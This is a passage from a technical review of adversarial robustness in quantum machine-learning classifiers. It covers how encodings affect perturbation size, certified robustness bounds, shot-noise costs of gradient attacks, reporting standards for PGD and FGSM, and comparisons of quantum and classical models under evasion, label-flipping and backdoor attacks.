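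The result also depends on how the software defines the rotation. *Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2026) uses an angle encoding that turns each qubit by 2x instead of x. The fidelity per qubit is then cos²δ, and a change of 0.1 on each of 8 qubits gives an infidelity of 0.077, nearly four times as much. Scaling pixel values from [0, 1] to [0, π] has a similar effect. It turns a budget of 0.1 into 0.314 radians, which raises the infidelity for 8 qubits from 0.020 to 0.18.

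Under amplitude encoding, which normalizes the input, the fidelity depends only on the angle between the old and new feature vectors:

F = (x · x′)² / (‖x‖² ‖x′‖²).

Suppose every pixel of an image is 0.3. Raising them all by 0.1 leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so the circuit receives the same state. Raising half the pixels by 0.1 and lowering the rest by 0.1 gives an infidelity of 0.10. If every pixel starts at 0.6, the same mixed change gives 0.027. None of these results depends on the number of pixels.

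Amplitude and angle encoding differ most when the attacker changes a single feature. In a 256-pixel image of uniform brightness 0.3, setting one pixel to 1 gives an infidelity of 0.020 under amplitude encoding and 0.79 under angle encoding with a range from 0 to π.

Neither formula covers circuits that encode the data several times, with trainable gates in between, because these have no separate encoded state. Researchers can measure the distance between the clean and perturbed states at the end of such a circuit, but that distance depends on the trained angles as well as on the attack.

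A study should therefore report the size of the input change and the norm used to measure it, every scaling step from the raw data to the rotation angle or amplitude, and the infidelity between the original and perturbed encoded states. Under amplitude encoding, the infidelity varies between inputs, so a median and a maximum are more useful than one example. The size of the input change is still needed for comparisons with classical baselines, which have no quantum state.

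A report should also specify which state distance it uses. Some authors use trace distance, which for noiseless states equals √(1 − F), so an infidelity of 0.020 is a trace distance of 0.14. Guan, Fang and Ying (2020) prefer fidelity in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*, arguing that trace distance describes how well one measurement can distinguish two states, while a classifier measures many copies of its input.

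### The robustness radius and its bounds

For a correctly labelled state ρ, the robustness radius is the smallest infidelity between ρ and any state σ with a different label:

ε*(ρ) = min {1 − F(ρ, σ) : label(σ) ≠ label(ρ)}.

The formal definition of the radius in *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* has a misprint. It takes the largest distance to a state with the same label, while the chapter's theorem on computing the radius uses the correct minimum.

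The label probabilities alone give a lower bound on the radius. Let p₁ be the probability of the predicted label and p₂ that of the runner-up. No state within an infidelity of

½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

can have a different label. For two classes, the proof takes three steps:

1. Let the perturbed state σ have label probabilities q₁ and q₂. A measurement cannot make two states easier to distinguish than they already are, so √F(ρ, σ) ≤ √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂).
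2. To change the label, σ needs q₁ ≤ ½. Since p₁ is above ½, the right-hand side is then largest at q₁ = q₂ = ½, where it equals (√p₁ + √p₂)/√2.
3. Squaring this and using p₁ + p₂ = 1 gives F ≤ ½ + √(p₁p₂). The infidelity of any state with a different label is therefore at least ½ − √(p₁p₂), which equals ½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, √(p₁p₂) is 0.4 and the bound is 0.10. Under the standard angle encoding, this guarantees that the predicted label stays the same if no feature changes by more than about 0.23 radians with 8 qubits, or 0.145 radians with 20.

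Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, reached the same two-class bound by treating the classifier as a test for distinguishing the original state from the perturbed one. If even the best test with the classifier's error rate on the original state would fail to detect the perturbed state more than half the time, the classifier must give both states the same label. They also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for any state beyond it, some classifier with the same p₁ on the original input would change its label. The classifier under study may still be more robust than that worst case. For more than two classes, when p₁ and p₂ do not add up to one, they left open whether their condition is tight.

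On hardware, and in any simulation with a limited number of shots, p₁ is only an estimate. At p₁ = 0.8, an error of 0.01 in the probability changes the bound by about 0.0075. Weber and colleagues handle this by subtracting a safety margin from the measured share of shots:

p_low = p_measured − √(ln(1/α)/(2N)),

where N is the number of shots and α is the accepted chance of error. If p_low is ½ or less, the procedure gives no certificate. The table shows the effect for a measured share of 0.8 and α = 0.05.

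| Shots | Safe value of p₁ | Certified infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.678 | 0.033 |
| 1,024 | 0.762 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.788 | 0.091 |
| No sampling error | 0.800 | 0.100 |

At 1,024 shots, any input with a measured share below about 0.538 gets no certificate. The 5% error chance applies to each input separately, so on average, up to five of every 100 certificates could rest on a p₁ that is too high. Dividing α by 100 gives 95% confidence in all 100 together, but lowers the certified infidelity in this example to 0.061. Two studies with equally robust models can report different certified radii because one used more shots or a stricter α.

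A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius. If an attacker finds a state at infidelity 0.15 with a different label, the radius is at most 0.15. Since the certified lower bound is 0.10, the true radius is between 0.10 and 0.15. A wide gap may mean that the attack was weak, the certified bound was loose, or both.

Both bounds must refer to the same state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, report an average gap of about 0.003 between the bounds for a 20-qubit classifier, but they measured infidelity on the single output qubit. A circuit can bring two input states closer but cannot move them further apart, so the 20-qubit inputs may have differed much more than the output qubits did. In the task where the classifier receives ready-made quantum states, their lower bound holds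 for the input states, but their upper bound does not, because a small change in the output qubit doesn't prove that a small change in the input was enough to flip the label. In their other task, classifying images of the letters Q and T, the pixels enter through the same gates as the trained angles, so there is no separate input state to compare.

### Computing the exact radius

Researchers can compute the radius exactly if they have full knowledge of the circuit and its noise. Guan and colleagues do this by semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, such as the density matrices that describe quantum states. For each wrong label k, the program finds the density matrix σ that minimizes 1 − F(ρ, σ) among those for which k is at least as probable as the correct label. The smallest result over all wrong labels is the radius, and the corresponding σ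 is an adversarial example on the decision boundary.

The problem is convex because quantum operations and measurements are linear. If σ is a mixture of two states, each label's probability is the same mixture of the two original probabilities. A mixture of two states that both favour k over the correct label therefore also favours k. The allowed states form a convex set, and infidelity is a convex function on it, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Classical neural networks lack this property because their layers include nonlinear functions.

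This advantage doesn't extend to the classical features. The encoding is nonlinear, since it turns x into cos(x/2) and sin(x/2), and a mixture of two encoded images is generally not the encoding of any image. The program searches all density matrices, including many that an attacker who controls only the pixels could never produce. The distance it finds is still a valid guarantee against that attacker, but it may be much smaller than the distance the attacker needs. Even restricting the search to pure states, which involve no mixing, makes the problem non-convex and NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

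The other obstacle is how quickly the computation grows with the number of qubits. Guan and colleagues report that the worst-case complexity of one program is proportional to N^6.5, where N is the dimension of the state space. Since N is 2ⁿ for n qubits, each extra qubit multiplies the complexity by about 90, although they call the method efficient because it is polynomial in N. To reduce the work, they compute the certified lower bound first and run the full program only on inputs that the bound does not certify as robust. The VeriQR software implements this strategy. The records for an exact radius should include the noise model, since the calculation applies only to the circuit and noise entered.

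### Assumptions behind a guarantee

The certified bound above covers any change to the state within a given distance. Dowling and colleagues instead consider attackers who can change only the classical data. Their guarantees vary with the encoding and the kind of attack.

Dowling and colleagues' guarantee against weak attacks holds for any circuit: the label cannot change while the trace distance between the encoded states stays below |⟨Z⟩|/2. At p₁ = 0.8, ⟨Z⟩ is 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, or an infidelity of 0.09 for noiseless states, slightly stricter than the 0.10 above. Under angle encoding, the guarantee covers input changes of up to roughly 1/√n per feature. Under amplitude encoding, the limit on input changes does not shrink as the number of features grows. Both results require |⟨Z⟩| to be reasonably large, which Dowling and colleagues can expect only for inputs from the same distribution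 as a sufficiently large training set.

Robustness depends heavily on the distribution of input states. According to *Robust in Practice*, it falls exponentially with the number of qubits for states drawn uniformly at random from all possible states, but only as a mild polynomial for states generated smoothly from a simpler random source, which model realistic data. A theorem about random states is therefore little guide to images, and vice versa.

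For strong attacks, Dowling and colleagues also need assumptions about the circuit. Under angle encoding, their protection against changes to a few features requires a circuit that does not spread local information widely across the qubits. Their protection against universal attacks, which use one perturbation to fool the model on every input, requires a chaotic circuit. Chaos is a stronger condition than spreading information, so one angle-encoded circuit can't satisfy both requirements. The universal case also rests on a conjecture, which they support with numerical tests and a proof under stricter conditions.

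A report that calls a model "provably robust" must specify which changes the attacker can make, how the data are encoded and distributed, what conditions the circuit has to satisfy, and whether each step is proved or conjectured.

### What the scores measure

Researchers usually reduce the results for many inputs to one score. The table lists the common ones.

| Score | Calculation | What it hides |
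|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Share of inputs that keep the correct label at a given budget | Whether the share is of all inputs or only those labelled correctly at first; whether it rests on a proof or an attack that failed |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked inputs whose label changed | Accuracy before the attack; inputs left out of the count |
| Retention | Score under attack divided by score before it | The starting score and its distance from the chance floor |
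| Sensitivity score | Change in the output per unit of perturbation | Whether any label changed |
| Median distortion | Middle value of the smallest successful changes found | The spread; inputs that the attack never fooled |

Robust accuracy has at least two definitions. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* defines it as the share of correctly labelled inputs that are robust, while Weber and colleagues define it as the share of all test inputs that are both correctly labelled and robust. If a model labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly and 60 of those are robust, its robust accuracy is 75% by the first definition and 60% by the second. Readers who know the accuracy before the attack can convert one into the other.

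Certified robust accuracy and accuracy under an attack cannot be converted into each other. Suppose a certificate covers 40% of inputs and 70% keep their correct label under PGD, with both budgets measured in the same distance. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Comparing one model's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under PGD would therefore favor the second model even if the two were equally robust.

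If researchers perturb only the correctly labelled inputs and leave the other predictions unchanged, retention of accuracy is one minus the attack success rate. The attack success rate does not determine retention of macro-F1 in the same way. For example, suppose a detector labels 80 attacks and 20 natural events perfectly, and an adversary then flips 20 of the 100 predictions, for an attack success rate of 20%. Macro-F1 falls from 1 to 0.44 if all 20 are natural events, but only to 0.76 if all 20 are attacks.

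A median distortion of 0.2 means that the attack fooled half the inputs with changes of 0.2 or less, provided that the median includes inputs on which the attack failed. It does not show how many inputs the attack would fool with a budget of 0.1. The full list of distances would show this for every budget, at least for that attack. Converting a median in input units into a median infidelity also requires the individual perturbations, except in special cases such as angle encoding with an equal change to every feature.

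Sensitivity scores are the least directly tied to labels. Zhang and colleagues convert the probability p of one class into a "quantum logit", L = ln(p/(1 − p)). The sensitivity S is the change in L under attack divided by the perturbation size, which is expressed as a fraction of the feature's range. The robustness score is the average of 1/(1 + e^S) over the inputs. If S uses the absolute change in L, a model that ignores its input has S = 0 and scores 0.5. That is higher than the best scores they report, 0.330 for the letter images and 0.339 for the quantum states, both after they added adversarial examples to the training data.

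Noise can raise this score without preventing any errors. Suppose an attack with a perturbation size of 0.2 moves ⟨Z⟩ from 0.6 to −0.1, which flips the label. If noise halves every value of ⟨Z⟩, the same attack moves it from 0.3 to −0.05 and still flips the label. The robustness score rises roughly 75-fold, from about 0.0004 to 0.027, while the certified bound for the original input falls from 0.10 to 0.023.

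This affects how to read Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, in which the quantum model on the processor scored more than 64 times as high as a classical network. They attribute the difference to hardware noise, which they show mathematically lowers S. In noiseless simulations at ten model sizes, the quantum model and the classical network each scored higher at five, so the scores show no advantage from the quantum model itself. The simulated scores were between 0.04 and 0.11, but the 20-qubit model on the processor scored 0.0089 on the letter images before adversarial training. If noise were the only difference, the processor should have scored higher than the simulations. The simulated quantum models had three qubits and a different circuit, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the processor's.

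## What an attack description must disclose

High accuracy under attack can mean the model is robust or the attack was weak. A description such as "PGD with ε = 0.1" doesn't let readers tell which, because it omits most of the settings that determine an attack's strength.

### Access, loss and budget

The term "white-box" has more than one meaning. Razavi-Far and colleagues include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows, while Nowmi and colleagues give the attacker control of the compiled circuit and the hardware that runs it. An attacker who controls the circuit could insert gates, so a test that only changes inputs covers only part of the threat. A black-box study should state whether the target returns labels or probabilities, and which data the attacker used to train any surrogate model. A surrogate trained on the target's own training set usually imitates the target better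 than one trained on a few hundred query results.

The choice of loss also matters. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists three popular choices: cross-entropy, the difference between two classes' raw outputs, and a rescaled version of that difference.

An attack that uses cross-entropy loss could fail on a classical baseline for numerical reasons but work on a quantum model. The loss gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In a very confident classical network, p can be so close to 1 that the computer rounds 1 − p to zero, and the attack stops changing the input. This doesn't happen in a quantum classifier that feeds four ⟨Z⟩ values directly into the usual softmax formula, because each value lies between −1 and 1, which limits p to at most e/(e + 3/e), or about 0.71.

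A study should also list every budget it tested. The smallest budget Nowmi and colleagues tested, 0.01, already cut the accuracy of a two-layer quantum model on MNIST by about half, so their results do not show where the decline began. Reporting only an average over budgets hides more, because the average depends on which budgets are included. *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* averaged accuracy over seven budgets from 0 to 0.5. Its description implies that the average includes the zero budget, at which there is no attack. If so, the reported average of 0.811 corresponds to about 0.80 over the six budgets with an actual attack. Stopping at 0.2 would probably have given a higher average for the same model.

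### Steps, restarts and failed runs

PGD also needs a step size α and a number of steps T. T steps can move a feature by at most αT, so ten steps of 0.005 can use only half of a budget of 0.1. Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial uses ten steps of 0.01, which is just enough to use the full 0.1 when starting from the original image if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A feature whose gradient reverses for one step ends at 0.08. With steps as large as α = 2ε, each reversal moves the feature from one edge of the allowed range to the other, so the attack cannot settle on any value in between.

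Many implementations start PGD at a random point within the budget and repeat it several times. The reported accuracy depends on the number of restarts and how a study combines them. For example, two runs that each leave 50% accuracy might fool the model on different halves of the test set. Averaging the runs gives 50% accuracy, but keeping the more successful attack for each input gives zero. Recording the random seeds lets others reproduce the runs and check how much the results vary.

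An attack description must also state the stopping rule. Some programs stop as soon as the label changes, while others complete every step and return the last point, which the model may once again label correctly. The choice can also affect transfer, because an attack that stops at the first success leaves the input barely across the surrogate's boundary, where a slightly different model may still label it correctly.

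An attack description must count runs that failed to complete separately from runs that completed without fooling the model. Suppose an attack fools the model on 60 of 100 inputs, does not fool it on 20 and crashes on 20. Its success rate is 60% if the researchers count the crashes as robust inputs and 75% if they drop them. Failed runs can outnumber completed ones, as in Islam and Shihavuddin's power-grid study, where one attack found no starting point for about three quarters of the rows on two models.

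### The cost of one gradient on hardware

A simulator can obtain the gradient by backpropagation, which returns the derivatives for all features at roughly the cost of a few simulated circuits. On a quantum processor, where the parameter-shift rule takes two circuits per feature, the cost is

circuit runs per gradient = 2 × shots × features.

For an image with 256 pixels and 1,000 shots per circuit, one gradient takes 512,000 circuit runs. Twenty PGD steps take about 10 million. At an assumed rate of 5,000 runs per second, the attack takes 34 minutes for one image and more than two days for 100 images, without restarts.

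This formula assumes that each feature sets one rotation angle. The circuit that encodes each of 256 pixels three times has 768 angles to shift, so a gradient takes 1.5 million runs. Under amplitude encoding, a pixel is not a rotation angle, so the rule doesn't apply to it directly. The attacker has to compute the gradient through the angles of the circuit that prepares the state or use finite differences.

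Finite differences estimate a derivative from two nearby inputs, as (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/2h. A small h works well in exact simulation, but with 1,000 shots per circuit and h = 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.2 when ⟨Z⟩ is near zero, compared with 0.022 for the parameter-shift rule. Both methods subtract two noisy measurements, but the finite-difference formula divides the result by 0.02 and the parameter-shift rule divides it by 2. A study that uses finite differences must therefore report both h and the number of shots. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) included a related zeroth-order attack, which uses model outputs instead of gradients.

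Using fewer shots weakens FGSM because shot noise can reverse the sign of an estimated derivative. The table shows the expected effect on a model with 256 features, each with a true derivative of 0.02, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The calculation assumes that ⟨Z⟩ responds linearly over this range.

| Shots per circuit | Circuit runs per gradient | Features moved the wrong way | Expected change in ⟨Z⟩ |
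|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51,200 | 39% | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 512,000 | 19% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 5,120,000 | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| Exact gradient | None | 0% | 0.51 |

An input with ⟨Z⟩ = 0.4 would normally withstand the attack at 1,000 shots but not at 10,000, even with the same model and budget.

These demands give researchers a strong reason to take fewer steps, perturb fewer features, or build the attack in simulation and transfer it to the chip. Zhang and colleagues used Mask-FGSM, which changes only selected features, on their superconducting processor. Ajmal and colleagues computed their gradients in simulation, even though their four features would have needed only 8,192 runs per gradient at 1,024 shots. Simulating noise also takes a lot of computation. Nowmi and colleagues skipped FGSM and PGD on noisy circuits because the computation would have taken too long.

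Query budgets are hard to compare because a "query" could mean one label, one circuit or one shot. Twenty steps of PGD on 256 features use 20 forward and 20 backward passes in a simulator, but more than 10,000 circuits on a device. A label-only attack with 600 queries at 1,000 shots each needs 600,000 runs, slightly more than a single hardware gradient for the same image. Readers can convert between these units if the study reports the number of circuits and the shots per circuit.

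### Obfuscated gradients and adapted attacks

A failed gradient attack is poor evidence of robustness, as classical machine learning researchers learned in the 2010s. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on gradients that were useless or misleading to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

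Some of these defences made the model's output change in jumps, which left no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so each gradient pointed in a different direction, or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attackers got around these defences by replacing the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, and rewriting the optimization problem to avoid the long chain.

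Quantum hardware can produce similar effects without any deliberate defence. Shot noise makes the gradient random, as in the table. Device noise that halves every ⟨Z⟩ leaves the labels unchanged but halves every derivative, which raises the share of wrong gradient signs at 1,000 shots from 19% to 33%. An attacker could cancel the effect with four times as many shots or take the gradient from a noiseless simulator.

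Razavi-Far and colleagues describe barren plateaus, where training gradients shrink exponentially with a circuit's depth or number of qubits. If inputs are encoded as rotation angles, gradients with respect to the inputs could shrink in the same way. The model might then resist PGD, which relies on these gradients, but still be easy to fool with a gradient-free attack.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the lessons from broken defences into a checklist. It asks for a precise threat model, accuracy without attack, every attack setting, and a curve of success against budget. It also gives tests that can expose a broken attack:

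- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to chance or below.
- Adding more steps should no longer change the result, which shows that the attack has converged.
- Attacks without gradients should not beat white-box gradient attacks.

The checklist's most demanding item is the adaptive attack, which an attacker who knows the defence designs to defeat it. *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detector that flags an image when a classical and a quantum classifier disagree about it. On FMNIST, a set of small clothing images, one version caught 736 of 1,000 attacked images and falsely flagged 227 of 1,000 clean ones. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that makes both classifiers give the same wrong label. This may not be hard,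 because West and colleagues also found that attacks on their quantum models tend to fool classical ones.

The study's second defence was adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. It clearly improved accuracy under quantum attacks. But those attacks were built on the original quantum model, so the retrained models faced only transferred attacks. The improvement could have been smaller under a white-box attack on each retrained model.

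### The same attack in different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently with the same budget. Cinà and colleagues measured this with AttackBench, which they used to test 102 attacks on nine image-recognition networks. AttackBench limits each attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and keeps the best perturbation found, even if the attack's library returns only the last one.

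For every image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. Together, these perturbations give a curve of the lowest known accuracy at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how close it comes to this curve, and 100% means it matches the best known result at every budget.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed on startup or mishandled class labels. A study that tested one model with AdvLib's APGD and another with the Toolbox's could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

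The best known curve is only an upper bound on robustness, because an attack outside the collection might do better. All nine networks are classical, so the ranking of attacks may not carry over to quantum models. But the gap between libraries is large enough that a report should name the library, its version and any settings left at their defaults.

### Attacks between quantum and classical image classifiers

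West and colleagues' benchmark is the main source for the idea that quantum classifiers resist classical attacks. It used ten-class MNIST and FMNIST images, CIFAR photographs of ships and trucks, and Celeb-A portraits that the models classified by hair colour. Amplitude encoding fitted the full images into 10 or 12 qubits. The quantum circuits had 200 to 1,000 layers and ran in noiseless simulation. The 200-layer quantum model had 6,000 or 7,200 parameters. The classical models were a convolutional network with about a million parameters and the larger ResNet18.

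One study ran FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks designed to need no manual tuning, on 250 test images from each dataset. White-box attacks quickly broke both the quantum and classical models. When transferred to other models, attacks built on the convolutional network also fooled ResNet18, but the 200-layer quantum model kept a reasonable accuracy even at perturbation budgets above 0.2. Attacks built on the quantum model fooled both classical networks.

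They attribute this to differences in the features the models learn. The perturbations that fooled the classical networks looked like noise, while those that fooled the quantum models made recognizable changes, such as adding sleeves to a T-shirt. If quantum models rely on more meaningful features, an attack on them would also alter features that classical networks use, but an attack on the obscure features used by classical networks would not affect the quantum models.

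Low starting accuracy doesn't easily explain the resistance. On MNIST the 200-layer quantum model scored 83.2% without attack and the convolutional network 100%, but on Celeb-A the two were close, at 76.8% and 81.6%. The choice of surrogate is a stronger limitation. Attacks on the 200-layer quantum model transferred to a 500-layer one, though less well than attacks transferred between the classical networks. An ordinary computer can simulate 12 qubits, so an attacker can build a quantum surrogate. West and colleagues expect the protection to grow for future quantum classifiers that learn features classical networks can't, but these experiments can't test that.

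Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, objected that the benchmark had used only amplitude encoding and had not examined the effect of training choices. They made a set of 16 × 16 images of four simple symbols to see whether a perturbation turned one symbol into another. They used both an amplitude-encoded model and a re-uploading model, which enters each pixel into the circuit three times.

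One of the two classical models was a small convolutional network with 1,024 parameters. The other was a Fourier network, which adds up sines and cosines of the weighted inputs. A re-uploading circuit computes a function of the same form, so the Fourier network is a classical counterpart of the quantum model. The unregularized models all reached at least 99% validation accuracy, which removes the differences in starting accuracy that complicate other comparisons.

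White-box PGD sharply reduced the accuracy of all four models. At a budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, attacks transferred well among the two classical models and the re-uploading model. Attacks built on the Fourier network lowered the re-uploading model's accuracy by 0.5. Attacks barely transferred to or from the amplitude-encoded model.

The re-uploading model was also easier to attack after 100 passes through the training data than after 20. Its Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of input change, rose from 73 to 106. Wendlinger and colleagues then trained versions with a penalty on large encoding weights. With the strongest penalty, the bound was 13.5 after 20 passes and 11.8 after 100, and the models were more resistant to attacks from the Fourier network.

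These bounds are useful for comparing versions of one model, but they are too loose to certify robustness at the tested budgets. Changing each of 256 pixels by 0.1 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.6, so even a bound of 11.8 allows the output to change by about 19, while a ⟨Z⟩ value can change by at most 2.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security*, a summary by two of the researchers, concludes that the quantum models were generally no more robust, because classical attacks transferred to them. The attacks did transfer to the re-uploading model, but the amplitude-encoded model resisted them, as West and colleagues' models had.

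Quanvolutional networks use small quantum circuits as image filters. *AdvQuNN* (2024) reports that they are up to 60% more robust than classical convolutional networks on MNIST and up to 40% more robust on FMNIST. These are the largest gains across several circuits and attacks, so they don't show what a typical circuit achieves. *RobQuNNs* (2024) also gives the 60% figure for MNIST and finds the advantage mainly at small perturbation budgets. It finds these networks neither more nor less vulnerable than usual to attacks crafted on other models, whichever circuit the networks use.

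### Poisoning and evasion in one study

Nowmi and colleagues ran training-time and test-time attacks. Their quantum models combine a nine-qubit circuit of 2 to 50 layers with a small classical output layer. They compared these models with a classical multilayer perceptron on MNIST and AZ-Class, a collection of Android malware from 23 families. They averaged results over three runs with different seeds and concluded that quantum models are more robust to flipped training labels but much more vulnerable to gradient attacks.

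In the label-flipping test, half the training labels were wrong. The classical model kept about half its accuracy on both datasets. The quantum models kept 91% to 94% of theirs on AZ-Class and 79% to 103% on MNIST. Nowmi and colleagues caution that this is not fundamental quantum resistance. Most of the quantum models had less accuracy to lose, and compressing the data may have removed details that would have made the wrong labels more harmful.

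The first explanation does not cover their best model. The 50-layer amplitude-encoded circuit scored 92.6% on clean MNIST and kept 97% of that accuracy (about 90%), while the classical model fell to about 48%. Memorization may explain the gap. If the wrong labels are spread over nine other digits, the correct label is still by far the most common for each kind of image. A model that learns only the broad pattern will therefore get most images right, while one that memorizes individual labels will reproduce many of the errors.

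A second attack, QUID, supports this reading. It poisons training data by giving each selected sample the label of the class whose encoded states are furthest away, which tends to concentrate the wrong labels in a few classes. With half the labels poisoned, the quantum models kept 9% to 26% of their accuracy in noiseless simulation. These models were trained on smaller samples of the data, so the two tests aren't exactly comparable, but "50% poisoned labels" is an incomplete description without the rule for choosing the new labels.

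The two backdoor attacks gave uneven results. One uses a proxy model to plant a trigger. After poisoning 30% of the target class, it succeeded on at least 96% of inputs to the amplitude-encoded models without noise, and usually much less often on the angle-encoded ones. The other, QTrojan, adds gates to the circuit. The original work reported 100% success on tasks with two or four classes. In this study, QTrojan's success rate never exceeded 20.8% on MNIST, which has 10 classes, or 7.4% on AZ-Class, which has 23, with or without simulated noise. Guessing would hit the target class half the time with two classes and about 4% of the time with 23, so papers should report the number of classes alongside a targeted attack's success rate.

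Under gradient attacks, the classical model was far more robust at the smallest budget. On MNIST with ε = 0.01, it kept 98% of its accuracy under PGD, compared with 48% for the two-layer angle-encoded model and 24% for the 50-layer amplitude-encoded one. On AZ-Class, the order appeared to reverse at larger budgets. The table gives the share of accuracy kept, with the implied accuracy in brackets.

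| Attack on AZ-Class | Classical model | Two-layer angle-encoded model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.97 (93%) | 0.39 (19%) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.30 (29%) | 0.32 (16%) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 0.13 (12%) | 0.28 (14%) |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.97 (93%) | 0.39 (19%) |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.10 (10%) | 0.31 (15%) |
| PGD, ε = 0.15 | 0.02 (2%) | 0.26 (13%) |

Under FGSM at 0.10, the quantum model leads only because it started at 49.8% accuracy and the classical model at 95.9%. The classical model is still well ahead in actual accuracy. Under PGD, the quantum model leads at the two larger budgets by either measure.

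Even that lead may reflect a weak attack. For the classical model, switching from FGSM to PGD at ε = 0.10 cut the retained share from 0.30 to 0.10. For the quantum model, the switch made almost no difference, and neither did raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.15. The Carlini checklist treats both patterns as warning signs. On the 50-layer version of this model, FGSM levelled off at 0.15 while PGD reduced the share to 0.02, so the plateau there came from the attack. More steps, several restarts and a gradient-free attack would show whether the two-layer model is really more robust.

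### What the main studies disclose

None of the three main studies gives the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts for its PGD tests. The table compares their descriptions of evasion attacks.

| Field | West and colleagues | Wendlinger and colleagues | Nowmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White-box and transfer | White-box and transfer | White-box |
| Loss | General formula, with cross-entropy as an example | General formula; cross-entropy in training | Not named |
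| Norm | Largest change to any feature | Largest change to any feature | Not stated |
| Budgets | Curves that extend beyond 0.2 | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.01, 0.10 and 0.15 |
| PGD steps and step size | Not stated for tests; three steps in adversarial training | Not stated | Not stated |
| Restarts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Repeats | Not stated | Five training seeds | Three seeds, with significance tests |
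| Source of gradients | Noiseless simulation | PennyLane software through PyTorch | Noiseless simulation |
| Shots per gradient | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stopping rule and failed runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Inputs attacked | 250 per dataset | 100 | Full test sets |
| Adaptation to a defence | Retrained models faced attacks built on the original model | Penalized models faced attacks from the Fourier network | No defence against evasion tested |

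Some of the blanks matter less than others. Shot counts are irrelevant if the simulation was exact, which seems likely in all three cases. AutoAttack sets its own step sizes, and West and colleagues found similar trends with it, so the missing PGD settings probably don't undermine their main result. Query budgets don't apply, because none of these attacks queries the target while building its examples. The table leaves out *ATTAQ* (Marchiori and Conti, 2025), a workshop paper on the same subject whose public bibliographic record lists no abstract or results.

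Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in attacker access and data encoding. West and colleagues call quantum models more robust because attacks from classical surrogates failed, while Nowmi and colleagues call them more vulnerable because white-box attacks succeeded. White-box attacks also succeeded in West and colleagues' study. In Wendlinger and colleagues' experiments, classical attacks succeeded against a re-uploading model, a type that West and colleagues did not test. Amplitude-encoded models resisted classical attacks in both the Wendlinger and West studies.

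Nowmi and colleagues do not state the attack's norm, which makes their comparison of quantum and classical models harder to interpret. The classical model received all the original features, while the angle-encoded circuits received nine principal components. If the attack changed each feature by up to 0.10, it could move a 784-pixel MNIST image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8 but a nine-component input by only 0.3. The components may also have had a different scale, so we can't tell from the description which model the comparison favored, if either.

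It is hard to tell why attacks on West and colleagues' amplitude-encoded model fooled classical networks when attacks on Wendlinger and colleagues' did not. The first study tested larger budgets, while the second reports transfer results only for a budget of 0.1. The studies also used different circuits, images and classical networks, and may have used different numbers of attack steps or different stopping rules.

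Data scaling could also contribute to the difference in results. Wendlinger and colleagues normalized the images for the amplitude-encoded model, but they don't state whether the budget applied before or after normalization. In a 256-pixel image scaled to length one, the typical pixel value is about 0.06, so a change of 0.1 would exceed most pixel values. Repeating both experiments with one budget scale, step count and stopping rule would show whether the models themselves behave differently.

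## Shared datasets and matched classical baselines

West et al. and Wendlinger et al. attacked models trained on different image datasets, which makes their transfer results harder to reconcile. A common dataset would remove that difference, and the field seems to have one already in MNIST. Classical datasets like it far outnumber quantum and specialized ones in the experiments that Razavi-Far et al. surveyed. But most researchers shrink MNIST images before encoding them, and how they shrink them changes both the task and the attack.

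### Why the images are small

Encoding an image in a quantum state takes either many qubits or many gates. Kiwit, Jobst and colleagues (2025), in *Typical Machine Learning Datasets as Low-Depth Quantum Circuits*, compare two encodings for a colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels. Angle encoding needs over 750,000 qubits, one for each colour value. Amplitude encoding needs only about 20, but the number of gates needed to prepare an arbitrary state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A 28 × 28 MNIST digit needs 784 qubits with angle encoding and 10 with amplitude encoding.

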